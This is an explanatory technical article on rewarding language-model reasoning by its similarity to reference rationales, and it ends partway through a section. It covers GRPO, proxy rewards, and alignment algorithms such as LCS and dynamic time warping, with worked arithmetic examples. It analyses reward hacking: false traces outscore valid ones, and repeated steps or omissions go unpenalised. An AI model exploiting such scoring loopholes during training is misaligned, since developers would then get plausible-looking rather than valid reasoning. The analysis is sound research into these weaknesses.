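# Rewarding AI reasoning for its similarity to a reference rationale

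## Background: reasoning traces, references and rewards

A similarity reward is a training score for language models that rises as a model's written reasoning gets closer to a worked solution that a person or a stronger model wrote beforehand. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards only a correct final answer. Developers add a similarity reward, or use it instead, when they want training to take the reasoning into account too. Since 2025, researchers have tried the idea on competition mathematics, software engineering, and questions about videos and medical images. It remains uncertain whether such training teaches a model to reason correctly or only to write text that resembles correct reasoning.

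### Reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On hard problems, models do better if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides this process into the query (everything the model receives), the reasoning trace and the answer. For example, the query might be "A coat costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?" The model might then write the trace "The sale price is 80 per cent of the original price. 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100" and give the answer £100. To grade or compare traces, software usually has to cut them into steps, often at the ends of sentences or at blank lines.

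The trace helps a model reach its answer, though not always in the way a reader would infer from the text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an analogy. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. Writing intermediate results on the board will help, but the person may do several sums mentally and write down only the last result, or use private abbreviations that an onlooker misreads. A language model is in a similar position, because only the text so far carries information from one token to the next.

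### How reinforcement learning changes a trace

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same question. A program scores the rollouts, and a parameter update makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely and those of low-scoring rollouts less likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on mathematics and code with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, as Science News explained in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The update still applies to every token in the rollout, so it changes the reasoning trace too.

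The algorithm in most of the work on similarity rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average reward of the group of rollouts instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

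A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. To keep training stable, the objective also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose the policy answers the coat question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.5. The correct rollout has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.5.

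Now suppose the four answers are £64, £96, £96 and £60. All are wrong, so every reward is 0. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and the standard deviation is zero too. Software then sets the advantages to zero, so the outcome reward has no influence on the update, even if the four attempts differed a good deal in quality.

Groups of rollouts often have uniform rewards, which provide no training signal. Koyluoglu (2026) notes in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that if a policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts has uniform rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a success rate of 5 per cent and eight rollouts, this is about 66 per cent. Koyluoglu also ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight times on each of 37,970 mathematics problems before any training. It was right every time or wrong every time on 51.4 per cent of them. *Train Less,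 Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems with no correct rollout correlates strongly with poorer model performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). That correlation would also appear if weaker models failed more problems, so it does not establish how much the lost signal harms performance.

Developers can discard uniform groups and sample more problems, or predict beforehand which problems will give mixed results. Neither method helps with problems that the policy never solves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the "dead zone" and makes them easier by giving the policy the start of a reference solution.

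A similarity reward scores the policy's text by using an algorithm to compare it with the reference. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, proposed such a reward for small models that rarely reach a correct answer. At each step, the policy sees the question and the reference's earlier steps, writes the next step, and receives a higher reward the closer that step is to the reference's. Other methods let the policy write a whole trace and compare that with the reference. If such a method gives the four wrong coat traces similarity scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their advantages are about 1.39, 0, −0.46 and −0.93, so training can proceed.

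Suppose the £64 trace scored 0.7 because it opens with the reference's first sentence, which is correct, and then multiplies by 0.8 where it should divide. If the reward applies to the whole trace, the update makes both the correct opening and the wrong multiplication more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Similarities of 0.07, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 would give exactly the same advantages as similarities ten times larger, although no trace in that group is close to the reference.

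A second reason to assess more than the answer is that a policy can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and an outcome reward reinforces both. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which 51.8 per cent of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with an invalid trace.

### Where reference rationales come from

Some references are worked solutions written by people, which are expensive to collect. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek-AI team (2025) observes that human responses often omit explicit reflection and checking, and argues that training on them can make it harder for a model to discover better strategies on its own.

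A stronger model, the teacher, can write references in bulk. Deng and colleagues took their references from a set of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and compared reasoning using the numbered steps in those solutions as units. They also point to a known hazard called "teacher hacking", in which the student picks up the teacher's particular flaws.

Search combined with a judge is a third source. Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision*, needed reasoning for medical image questions, but the datasets mostly gave only answers. They had two vision-language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2-VL-7B, propose reasoning steps in a branching tree. DeepSeek-R1 judged each step and pruned those it rejected, and the search continued until a branch reached the correct answer or hit a limit. DeepSeek-R1 is a text model, so it could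 not check steps against the image itself.

One of the resulting references has nine steps and a final answer to the question of whether the heart in a chest X-ray is of normal size. The fourth step is the observation that the heart "appears somewhat enlarged", and the eighth is the rule that a normal heart takes up less than half the width of the chest. No step includes a measurement or applies the rule, and the conclusion that the heart is not of normal size rests on the impression in the fourth step. The answer matches the dataset, but a policy that copied this reference perfectly would learn to state the rule without using it.

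### Two neighbouring methods

Developers who have a set of references can also train a model on them directly. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in each reference, by minimising the sum of −log p(token | question and preceding reference tokens). If the reference reads "original price" and the model would have written "initial price", the loss treats the difference as an error like any other. Deng and colleagues describe this as rigid imitation and argue that small models tend to overfit long and difficult demonstrations.

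With a similarity reward, the policy writes its own text and is scored on how similar it is to the reference. Depending on how the texts are compared, a paraphrase may score nearly as well as the original wording, and training can build on whatever the policy already does. Despite the different procedure, this method is similar to fine-tuning on the references, since an exact copy of the reference gets the best possible result under both. Many projects combine the two. Gulluk and Gevaert, for example, fine-tuned on their references first and then applied the similarity reward with the same ones.

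A process reward model is a separate model that grades each step of a trace. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on the judgements of human labellers, who marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. The dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of those probabilities. For the £64 coat trace, a good grader might give 0.95 to the opening sentence and 0.05 to the multiplication, for a score just under 0.05.

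Developers can also produce step labels without people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues a partial trace many times, and the score for the trace's last step is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This score measures how likely the model is to reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct, because a capable model can recover from an error.

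A process reward model needs no reference when it grades, so in principle it can accept a correct solution that takes an unusual route. However, it needs step labels and its own training run, and its grades are predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a policy can game a learned grader of steps much as it can game one of answers. A similarity reward needs no such grader. Gulluk and Gevaert count it as an advantage that their method does not require checking whether individual steps are correct, but the lack of this check is also the main reason to doubt similarity rewards.

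### Similar, plausible, valid and faithful

People use "good reasoning" to mean several different properties of a trace. The coat problem, with the reference "The sale price is 80 per cent of the original price. 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100", is enough to show how they differ.

- A trace is **similar** if it is close to the reference by some measure. "The sale price is 80 per cent of the original price. 80 × 0.8 = 64" differs from the reference in one symbol and one number, and it is wrong.
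- A trace is **plausible** if it looks right to a reader or a scoring rule. "The shop took off 20 per cent, so add 20 per cent back: 80 + 16 = 96" persuades many people. The discount was 20 per cent of the original price, however, and not of £80.
- A trace is **valid** if its steps are true and follow from what precedes them. "Call the old price p. A fifth of p came off, so 4p/5 = 80 and p = 100" is valid and shares hardly any wording with the reference.
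- A trace is **faithful** if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has met this puzzle before, recalls "100", and then writes out the reference's two sentences. The trace is similar, plausible and valid, but it is not faithful.

Faithfulness does not guarantee validity either. If a model actually adds 20 per cent back and writes that down, its trace is faithful but its answer is wrong. Some authors use "faithful" for text consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity.

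The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) concluded that training a system on written explanations to produce its own favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. A similarity reward also trains a model on written explanations, so the same concern applies. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles what human annotators marked, which is very nearly what a similarity reward computes.

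Validity is the easier of the two deeper properties to test, since a person or a program can check a trace line by line. No one can directly observe how a model reached its answer, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary across tasks and models.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

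A proxy reward is a quantity that a program can compute, used in place of something it cannot. Developers who use a similarity reward usually want valid reasoning, but they measure similarity to a reference because it is easy to compute. Similarity and validity may be correlated in the traces a model writes before training, but training then shifts the traces towards whatever raises the score. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can happen without any intention on the model's part, because the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely even when they score well for a bad reason.

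Outcome rewards are proxies too. *MOSS-ChatV* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work on "temporal hacking", in which models that answer questions about videos guess the outcome without reasoning about what happens over time. Tao and colleagues added a similarity reward to discourage this, but that reward is also a proxy.

Learned graders have the same weakness. Lightman and colleagues searched for solutions that their best process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each one contained a mistake that the grader had missed, so they sent these solutions to the labellers and retrained the grader on the new labels. Shao and colleagues likewise retrained their reward model as the policy changed. A similarity formula can't be retrained this way, so if wrong reasoning can score well under it, that stays true for the whole training run unless someone notices and changes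 the formula or the references.

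## Algorithms that compare two reasoning traces

To compute a similarity reward, a program splits the policy's reasoning trace and the reference rationale into units, compares the two lists of units, and turns the result into a number. The choice of unit can matter as much as the algorithm. One formula in this section gives the same correct trace a perfect score when the units are tokens and 0.20 when they are whole equations.

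Most of the methods rely on sequence alignment, which AudioLabs' teaching notebook *Common Subsequence Matching* describes as finding similar regions in two sequences and matching their elements. Biologists align DNA this way, and engineers align speech recordings. Developers of similarity rewards have borrowed algorithms from these fields, mostly unchanged.

### A worked example

Three pens at £4 each and two pads at £5 each cost £22. Suppose the reference rationale has three steps:

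3×4=12, 2×5=10, 12+10=22

Three traces will serve for comparison.

- The **wrong copy** repeats the reference except for its last number: 3×4=12, 2×5=10, 12+10=23.
- The **paraphrase** does the same sums with the price before the quantity: 4×3=12, 5×2=10, 12+10=22.
- The **different route** is 4+5=9, 2×9=18, 18+4=22. A pen and a pad together cost £9, two such pairs cost £18, and the third pen brings the total to £22.

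Only the wrong copy contains a false step, so a grader that checked validity would put it last. If every number and symbol counts as one token, the reference and all three traces have 15 tokens each. (The tokenizer of a real language model may divide them differently.)

### What the program compares

**Tokens or characters.** The simplest approach is to compare the text directly. Deng and colleagues do this one numbered step at a time. Their policy writes private thinking and then the step, and the program compares only the step with the reference. The thinking can therefore take any form, as long as it leads to a step that looks like the teacher's. A solution with N steps yields N − 1 training items.

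**Sentence embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate neural network computes from a sentence, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Gulluk and Gevaert embed each reasoning step with a public model called all-mpnet-base-v2 and add the final answer as the last element of the sequence. A program can compare two embeddings by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between them, or by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For embeddings of length one the two measures are equivalent, since

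distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine)

and a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 0.63. Embeddings suit paraphrase well. "The pens come to £12" and "Twelve pounds for the pens" should be close together. However, "The pens come to £13" may be just as close, because the embedding summarises the whole sentence and one digit is a small part of it.

**Sentence pairs scored by ROUGE.** ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that researchers devised for judging automatic summaries. Tao and colleagues split both texts into sentences with standard language-processing software, and compute three ROUGE scores for every pair of sentences. ROUGE-1 measures the share of single words in common, ROUGE-2 the share of adjacent word pairs, and ROUGE-L the longest run of words that occurs in the same order in both, gaps allowed. The distance between two sentences is

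d = 1 − (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-2 + ROUGE-L) / 3

In the pens example, this measure puts the false step 12+10=23 closer to its reference than the correct step 4×3=12. Each equation counts as a sentence and each number or symbol as a word. The false step shares four of five words with its reference, 12+10=22, along with three of four adjacent pairs and four words in the same order, so d = 1 − (0.8 + 0.75 + 0.8)/3 = 0.22. The correct step shares all five words with its reference, 3×4=12, but only one of four adjacent pairs and three words in the same order, so d = 1 − (1 + 0.25 + 0.6)/3 = 0.38.

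**Anchors.** An anchor is a short symbolic unit that a program extracts from the trace, leaving the surrounding prose out of the comparison. *SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a different extraction rule for each subject. In mathematics, the program collects everything between LaTeX delimiters (the marks that set off a formula) and explicit assignments such as x = 5. It ignores bare numbers, so a trace gets no credit for merely mentioning the right constants. In science, a small grammatical parser pairs the dictionary form of each verb with its object, or with its subject if it has no object, and drops repeats. For commonsense questions, the program takes the main noun of each noun phrase and the verb that governs it, or the noun alone if no verb does.

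A chemistry question from the same paper shows the effect. In the teacher's rationale, the first reagent adds a methyl group, the next oxidizes the alcohol, and the last adds one carbon unit. The student calls the first reagent by a different name, but the step still matches because the anchor "add methyl group" leaves out the subject. For the last step, the student writes that the reagent "removes a methylene unit", which does not match "add carbon unit". Li and colleagues attribute this to imprecise terminology, but the step is false because the reagent adds a carbon atom. A correct synonym, such as "inserts a CH₂ group", would also have failed to match. The rule also drops the word "not", so "does not oxidize the alcohol" and "oxidizes the alcohol" produce the same anchor.

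In the pens example, if each equation stands between LaTeX delimiters, each equation is one anchor. The calculations below use "equations" in this sense.

### Jaccard overlap

Jaccard overlap treats each text as a set, without order or repetition, and divides the number of units that both sets contain by the number that at least one contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The reference has ten distinct tokens: 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 12, 22, ×, + and =. The wrong copy has nine of these plus 23, so it scores 9/11 = 0.82. The different route has seven of the reference's tokens plus 9 and 18, so it scores 7/12 = 0.58. The paraphrase has exactly the reference's ten tokens and scores 1.00.

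But the trace 3×5=12, 2×4=10, 12+10=22 also has exactly those ten tokens and scores 1.00, though its first two equations are false.

Whole equations are less likely to match by accident. The wrong copy and the reference contain four distinct equations between them and share two, so the wrong copy scores 0.50. The paraphrase shares only the final sum and scores 1/5 = 0.20, and the different route scores 0. Order still has no effect, so a trace that opens with 12+10=22 and works out the 12 and the 10 afterwards scores 1.00.

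### Matching blocks

Python, a widely used programming language, comes with a tool called SequenceMatcher for comparing files and other sequences. Python's *difflib* documentation describes the method, which is older and slightly more elaborate than a similar algorithm that Ratcliff and Obershelp published in the late 1980s. The tool finds the longest unbroken block that occurs in both sequences. It then repeats the search in the parts to the left of that block, and again in the parts to the right, until nothing more matches. If the blocks contain M elements altogether and the two sequences contain T elements altogether, then

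similarity = 2M / T

Deng and colleagues use this ratio as their reward. In the pens example, the wrong copy has a single matching block of 14 tokens and scores 28/30 = 0.93. For the paraphrase, the longest matching block is the seven tokens from the second equals sign to the end. The tool then finds the two-token block "= 12" to the left of it and one more matching token on each side of "= 12", so M = 11 and the score is 22/30 = 0.73.

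The longest blocks that the different route shares with the reference are two tokens long, and there are several of them. SequenceMatcher breaks the tie by choosing the block that starts earliest in the first sequence the programmer supplies. If that is the reference, the tool starts with "4 =", which is near the start of the reference but near the end of the route. This leaves little to match on either side, so M = 4 and the score is 0.27. If the route comes first, the tool starts with "5 =" and matches six tokens in total, for a score of 0.40. The documentation includes a warning about this effect, with the example of "tide" and "diet", which score 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other.

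A second peculiarity affects long texts. By default, if a sequence has at least 200 items, the tool treats an item as junk when its repeats make up more than 1 per cent of the sequence. When the items are characters, any letter that occurs four times in a 200-character step reaches that threshold, as most common letters do, and can no longer start a match. Unless a programmer switches the rule off, a step of 199 characters and one of 201 may score quite differently because of their length rather than their reasoning. The rule is harmless for the tool's intended use, which is to find matches that "look right" to people comparing files.

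### Longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a list keeps the elements in order but may leave some out. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two lists is the longest subsequence that occurs in both. Unlike a matching block, it can skip elements.

Trying every subsequence would take far too long, so programs build the answer up from shorter stretches of text. Let L(i, j) be the length of the LCS of the first i elements of one list, a, and the first j elements of the other, b. It is zero if either stretch is empty. Otherwise

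L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if a_i = b_j
L(i, j) = max{L(i−1, j), L(i, j−1)} if they differ

If two elements match, they add one to the best result for the two shorter stretches. If they differ, at least one must be dropped, so the program tries dropping each and keeps the better result. Solving small problems and storing the answers in a table is called dynamic programming, and all the remaining algorithms use it.

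The table below shows the calculation comparing the paraphrase's first step, 4×3=12 (down the side), with the reference's first step, 3×4=12 (along the top).

| | start | 3 | × | 4 | = | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **×** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **=** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **12** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

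The algorithm fills in the table row by row. In the row for 4, the first match is in the column for 4, where the algorithm adds 1 to the 0 diagonally above and to the left. In the row for ×, the two multiplication signs match, but the diagonal neighbour is still 0 because the 4 comes before the sign in one text and after it in the other, so the cell is 1 rather than 2. The equals signs match and raise the count to 2, and the two 12s raise it to 3, so the LCS has three tokens.

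To turn the length into a score between 0 and 1, developers use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the policy's n units that belong to the LCS, and recall is the fraction of the reference's m units that do. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × LCS / (n + m)

The paraphrased step scores 6/10 = 0.60. The false step 12+10=23 shares four tokens with its reference and scores 8/10 = 0.80.

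Over the whole trace, the wrong copy has an LCS of 14 tokens with the reference and scores 28/30 = 0.93. The paraphrase has an LCS of 11 and scores 22/30 = 0.73. The different route shares eight tokens in order (4, =, 2, ×, =, +, =, 22) and scores 16/30 = 0.53. Five of those eight are operators or equals signs, which nearly any arithmetic would contain, so a large part of the 0.53 comes from the trace containing arithmetic at all.

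Li and colleagues apply the formula to anchors. With equations as the units, the wrong copy matches two of three equations and scores 4/6 = 0.67, the paraphrase scores 2/6 = 0.33, and the different route scores 0. Removing the prose means that the score no longer depends on how a trace introduces its equations. But the comparison is stricter about how the equations are written, because 4×3=12 and 3×4=12 are different strings and a partial match earns nothing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct alternative path can receive too little credit.

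They chose F1 because a flawed trace can have perfect precision or perfect recall. A trace that stops after 3×4=12 has a precision of 1, but its recall is one third and its F1 is 0.50. A trace with all three reference equations and three irrelevant ones has a recall of 1, a precision of one half and an F1 of 0.67. The wrong copy also scores 0.67, so one false conclusion lowers the score as much as adding three irrelevant equations to a correct solution. The score also depends on order. If a trace puts 12+10=22 before the two multiplications, only two of the three equations can belong to a common subsequence, and the score falls from 1.00 to 0.67.

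### Needleman-Wunsch alignment

LCS recognises only exact matches. The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which two biologists published in 1970 for comparing proteins, lets the programmer decide how good each pairing is and how much an unpaired element should cost. Let s(a_i, b_j) be the score for pairing two elements, and let g be a negative number, the gap penalty, for leaving an element without a partner. The best total for the first i and first j elements is

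F(i, j) = max{F(i−1, j−1) + s(a_i, b_j), F(i−1, j) + g, F(i, j−1) + g}

The three options are to pair the latest elements of the two lists, to leave out the latest element of the first list, or to leave out the latest element of the second. The table starts with F(0, 0) = 0, and each step along its top or left edge adds the gap penalty g. If a match scores 1, a mismatch scores 0 and there is no gap penalty, the result is the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS).

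A common choice is to score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. A perfect copy of the pens reference then scores 15, the wrong copy scores 14 − 1 = 13, and the paraphrase scores 11 − 4 = 7. The different route scores −1 because its best alignment has seven matching tokens and eight mismatches. These totals depend on text length, so a developer who wants scores between 0 and 1 has to rescale them.

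Gulluk and Gevaert tried this algorithm on sentence embeddings, as an alternative to the dynamic time warping described below. They score each pair of sentences by the cosine of the two embeddings. If the cosine is below a threshold, they subtract a fixed penalty so that the algorithm does not pair dissimilar sentences just to avoid a gap. For example, with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3, a cosine of 0.8 would score 0.8, but a cosine of 0.4 would score 0.1.

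They also use affine gap penalties, which charge more for starting a gap (g_o) than for continuing it (g_e). If starting costs 1 and continuing costs 0.2, a digression of three sentences in a row costs 1.4, while three separate digressions of one sentence cost 3. The program now has to remember whether it is already in a gap, so it fills in three tables. M holds the best total that ends in a pair, X the best that ends with a reference step unpaired, and Y the best that ends with a step of the policy's unpaired. With i counting the policy's steps and j the reference's,

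M(i, j) = s(a_i, b_j) + max{M(i−1, j−1), X(i−1, j−1), Y(i−1, j−1)}
X(i, j) = max{M(i, j−1) + g_o, X(i, j−1) + g_e, Y(i, j−1) + g_o}
Y(i, j) = max{M(i−1, j) + g_o, Y(i−1, j) + g_e, X(i−1, j) + g_o}

These gap settings let a developer directly control how much omitted reference steps and added steps each lower the score, whereas F1 merges the two into one number. For instance, a developer could set separate penalties for X and Y, with a large one for omitting a reference step and a small one for adding a step. Gulluk and Gevaert use the same penalties for both.

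### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) comes from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. It can pair an element of one sequence with several consecutive elements of the other, just as a short vowel in one recording corresponds to a drawn-out one in another. DTW adds up the distances between paired elements, so a low total means a close match.

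Mueller (2007), in *Dynamic Time Warping*, defines an alignment as a path through a grid that has one sequence along each side. The path has to satisfy three conditions. It starts with the two first elements and ends with the two last. It never goes backwards in either sequence. And at each move it advances by exactly one element in one sequence or in both, so it can't skip anything. The cost of a path is the sum of the distances between the elements it pairs, and the DTW distance is the cost of the cheapest path. If c(x_i, y_j) is the distance between two elements, the recurrence is

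D(i, j) = c(x_i, y_j) + min{D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i−1, j−1)}

with D(0, 0) = 0 and infinity everywhere else along the top and left edges, which forces the path to begin in the corner.

In the pens example, the wrong copy has a total ROUGE distance of 0.22, because two of its steps are identical to the reference's and the third is at a distance of 0.22. The paraphrase has a total of 0.77, with two steps at 0.38 and one at 0. The lowest total for the different route is 1.77, which comes from pairing its steps with the reference's in order, at distances of 0.73, 0.52 and 0.52.

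The path can't skip an element, so an omission raises the total distance indirectly. If a trace leaves out 2×5=10, the reference's second step still has to pair with something, and the closest available match is 3×4=12, at a distance of 0.73. An extra sentence that shares no words with the reference adds 1 to the total, wherever it appears.

DTW does not, however, penalize repetition. Mueller points out that a two-element sequence x₁, x₂ has a DTW distance of zero from x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₂. A trace that writes 3×4=12 ten times before it moves on is therefore a perfect match for the pens reference. The method is meant to ignore such repetition in speech recordings, where it can reflect slower speech, but repetition in a reasoning trace is more than a difference in speed.

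Mueller describes a variant that limits this stretching. The path may advance only by one element in both sequences, or by two in one and one in the other. This prevents an element from pairing with a long run of others, but it also lets the path skip some elements without penalty, and no path exists if one sequence is more than about twice as long as the other. The variant would remove the credit for repetition but leave some omitted or irrelevant reasoning steps unpenalised.

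The total also tends to grow with length, because a path has at least as many pairs as the longer sequence has elements. Gulluk and Gevaert, who measure the distance between embeddings, divide the total by the number of steps in the reference. This makes totals comparable between long and short references, but a policy's trace with many more sentences than its reference still accumulates extra distance.

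### Subsequence DTW

Subsequence DTW finds the stretch of a long sequence Y that best matches the whole of a shorter sequence X, the query. For example, it can find a short tune in a long recording without penalizing the music before and after it. AudioLabs' *Subsequence DTW* notebook describes two changes to standard DTW that make this possible. In the first row of the table, each cell holds only its own distance, D(1, j) = c(x₁, y_j), so the match can start anywhere in Y without adding distances from earlier elements. At the end, the program takes the smallest value in the last row instead of the value in the corner, so the match can also end anywhere.

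In the notebook's example, the distance between two numbers is their difference. The best match for the query 3, 0, 6 within 2, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 5, 2 is the stretch 4, 0, 0, 5, with a total distance of 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 2. Ordinary DTW must match all eight numbers, which gives a distance of 11.

Tao and colleagues use the reference rationale as the query and the policy's trace as the longer sequence. They want the reference to be the minimum a trace should contain, so that the policy is not penalized for exploring before or after the matching part. If a trace begins "I will price each item first" and continues with the three reference equations, ordinary DTW gives it a distance of 1 from the reference, and subsequence DTW gives it a distance of 0.

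Subsequence DTW also does not penalize false steps that come before or after the match. If the trace reaches 12+10=22 and then continues to 22+5=27, the distance is still 0, because the match ends before the mistake. Ordinary DTW gives 0.67. Within the match, subsequence DTW penalizes extra sentences as ordinary DTW does.

Tao and colleagues add a setting for jumps, which let the path pass over elements in either sequence. In their notation, P is the table of accumulated distances, i counts reference steps and j the policy's, and

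P(i, j) = d(i, j) + min{P(i−1, j−1), min over k of P(i−k, j), min over k of P(i, j−k)}

where k runs from 1 to the largest permitted jump. P(0, j) is 0 for every j, and P(i, 0) is infinite for every i above 0. With a largest jump of 1, no reference step can go unpaired. With a largest jump of 2, which their diagram of the method shows, the path can reach the reference's second step directly from the free starting row. A trace that leaves out 3×4=12 and consists only of 2×5=10 and 12+10=22 then has a distance of 0, although the reference was supposed to be a minimum.

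Anyone who reimplements this method should also check the table's orientation. The alignment routine takes the reference's sentences as rows, but the pseudocode for the training loop builds the table with the policy's sentences as rows. Without a transposition in between, the free ends would apply to the reference. The policy could then omit the start and end of the reference without penalty, but would be penalized for exploring.

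### From a distance to a reward

Jaccard overlap, 2M/T and F1 already lie between 0 and 1 and increase with similarity, so developers can use them as rewards directly. A DTW distance has no upper limit and decreases with similarity. Both groups that use it convert it with an exponential:

reward = exp(−α × distance)

A distance of 0 gives a reward of 1, and the reward falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant α sets how fast it falls. Gulluk and Gevaert in effect set α to 1, and Tao and colleagues leave it adjustable. With α = 1, the wrong copy, the paraphrase and the different route get rewards of 0.81, 0.46 and 0.17. With α = 0.5, they get 0.90, 0.68 and 0.41, so the order is the same but the differences are smaller.

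Dividing by the number of reference steps has a larger effect when references are long. Ten paraphrased steps, each at a distance of about 0.38, give a total distance of 3.83 and a reward of 0.02. Dividing by ten lowers the distance to 0.38 and raises the reward to 0.68.

The table below shows the results for the pens example. The Needleman-Wunsch scores are totals out of 15. The last two rows use the ROUGE distance with α = 1, without dividing by length or allowing jumps greater than one.

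| Algorithm and unit | Wrong copy | Paraphrase | Different route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, tokens | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Jaccard, equations | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Matching blocks, tokens | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.27 or 0.40 |
| LCS F1, tokens | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| LCS F1, equations | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Needleman-Wunsch, tokens | 13 | 7 | −1 |
| DTW, ROUGE distance | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Subsequence DTW, ROUGE distance | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

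The wrong copy ranks above both correct traces in every row except the first, and the trace that takes a different route ranks last in every row. One small arithmetic example cannot show how often this happens in practice, and embeddings might rank the paraphrase higher, but none of these formulas includes a term for whether a step is true.

Most developers add other rewards to make up for this. Gulluk and Gevaert, like Tao and colleagues, add the similarity reward to 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the required format. Li and colleagues use

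reward = format × (answer + 0.5 × F1)

where the format and answer terms are each 1 or 0. Under their formula the wrong copy gets 0.33, the different route 1.00 and the paraphrase 1.17, which is a sensible order. The answer term only helps when the mistake reaches the answer, though. The trace 3×4=13, 2×5=10, 12+10=22 contains a false step but ends correctly, and it gets 1.33, more than either valid trace. Deng and colleagues do not include an answer term in their step-by-step reward. A step gets its 2M/T score, or −1 if the output breaks the required format.

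All of these calculations take little compute. Li and colleagues measured 166.62 seconds per training step with answer and format rewards alone, 169.74 with their anchors and LCS, and 216.67 with a seven-billion-parameter process reward model.

### How the algorithms differ

How well an algorithm tolerates paraphrase depends mostly on the units it compares. Jaccard overlap, matching blocks and LCS require exact matches, so they tolerate a change of wording only if extracting the units removes it. Needleman-Wunsch and the two forms of DTW can use any measure of similarity between steps, and they tolerate paraphrase as well as that measure does.

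| Algorithm | Respects order | Tolerates paraphrase | Penalises omitted steps | Penalises extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | No | Only if the units stay identical; they may move | Yes | Yes, but repeats are free |
| Matching blocks (2M/T) | Yes | Only if the units stay identical | Yes | Yes |
| LCS with F1 | Yes | Only if the units stay identical; anchors ignore the prose around them | Yes, through recall | Yes, through precision |
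| Needleman-Wunsch | Yes | Yes with embeddings; no with exact tokens | Yes, by a gap penalty | Yes, by a gap penalty |
| DTW | Yes | Yes with embeddings; partly with ROUGE | Yes, because the step must pair with an unlike one | Yes, but repeats are free |
| Subsequence DTW | Yes | Yes with embeddings; partly with ROUGE | Yes, unless jumps let the path skip them | Only within the matched stretch; repeats are free |

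## What the formulas imply before any training

A scoring formula determines which of two traces earns the higher reward, so arithmetic can show which direction a similarity reward pushes a policy. Only experiments can show how far the policy moves, because that depends on the traces it samples. Most of the calculations below reuse the pens problem, with the reference 3×4=12, 2×5=10, 12+10=22.

### The highest-scoring trace

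Two lists cannot have a common subsequence longer than the shorter list. The F1 score, 2 × LCS / (n + m), therefore reaches 1 only when the policy's units are identical to the reference's. The same is true of the matching-blocks score. An exact copy of the reference also gets the top score under the other formulas, although some let reordered, repetitive or longer texts tie with it. No trace can score higher than the reference under any of these formulas, even if the reference is wrong.

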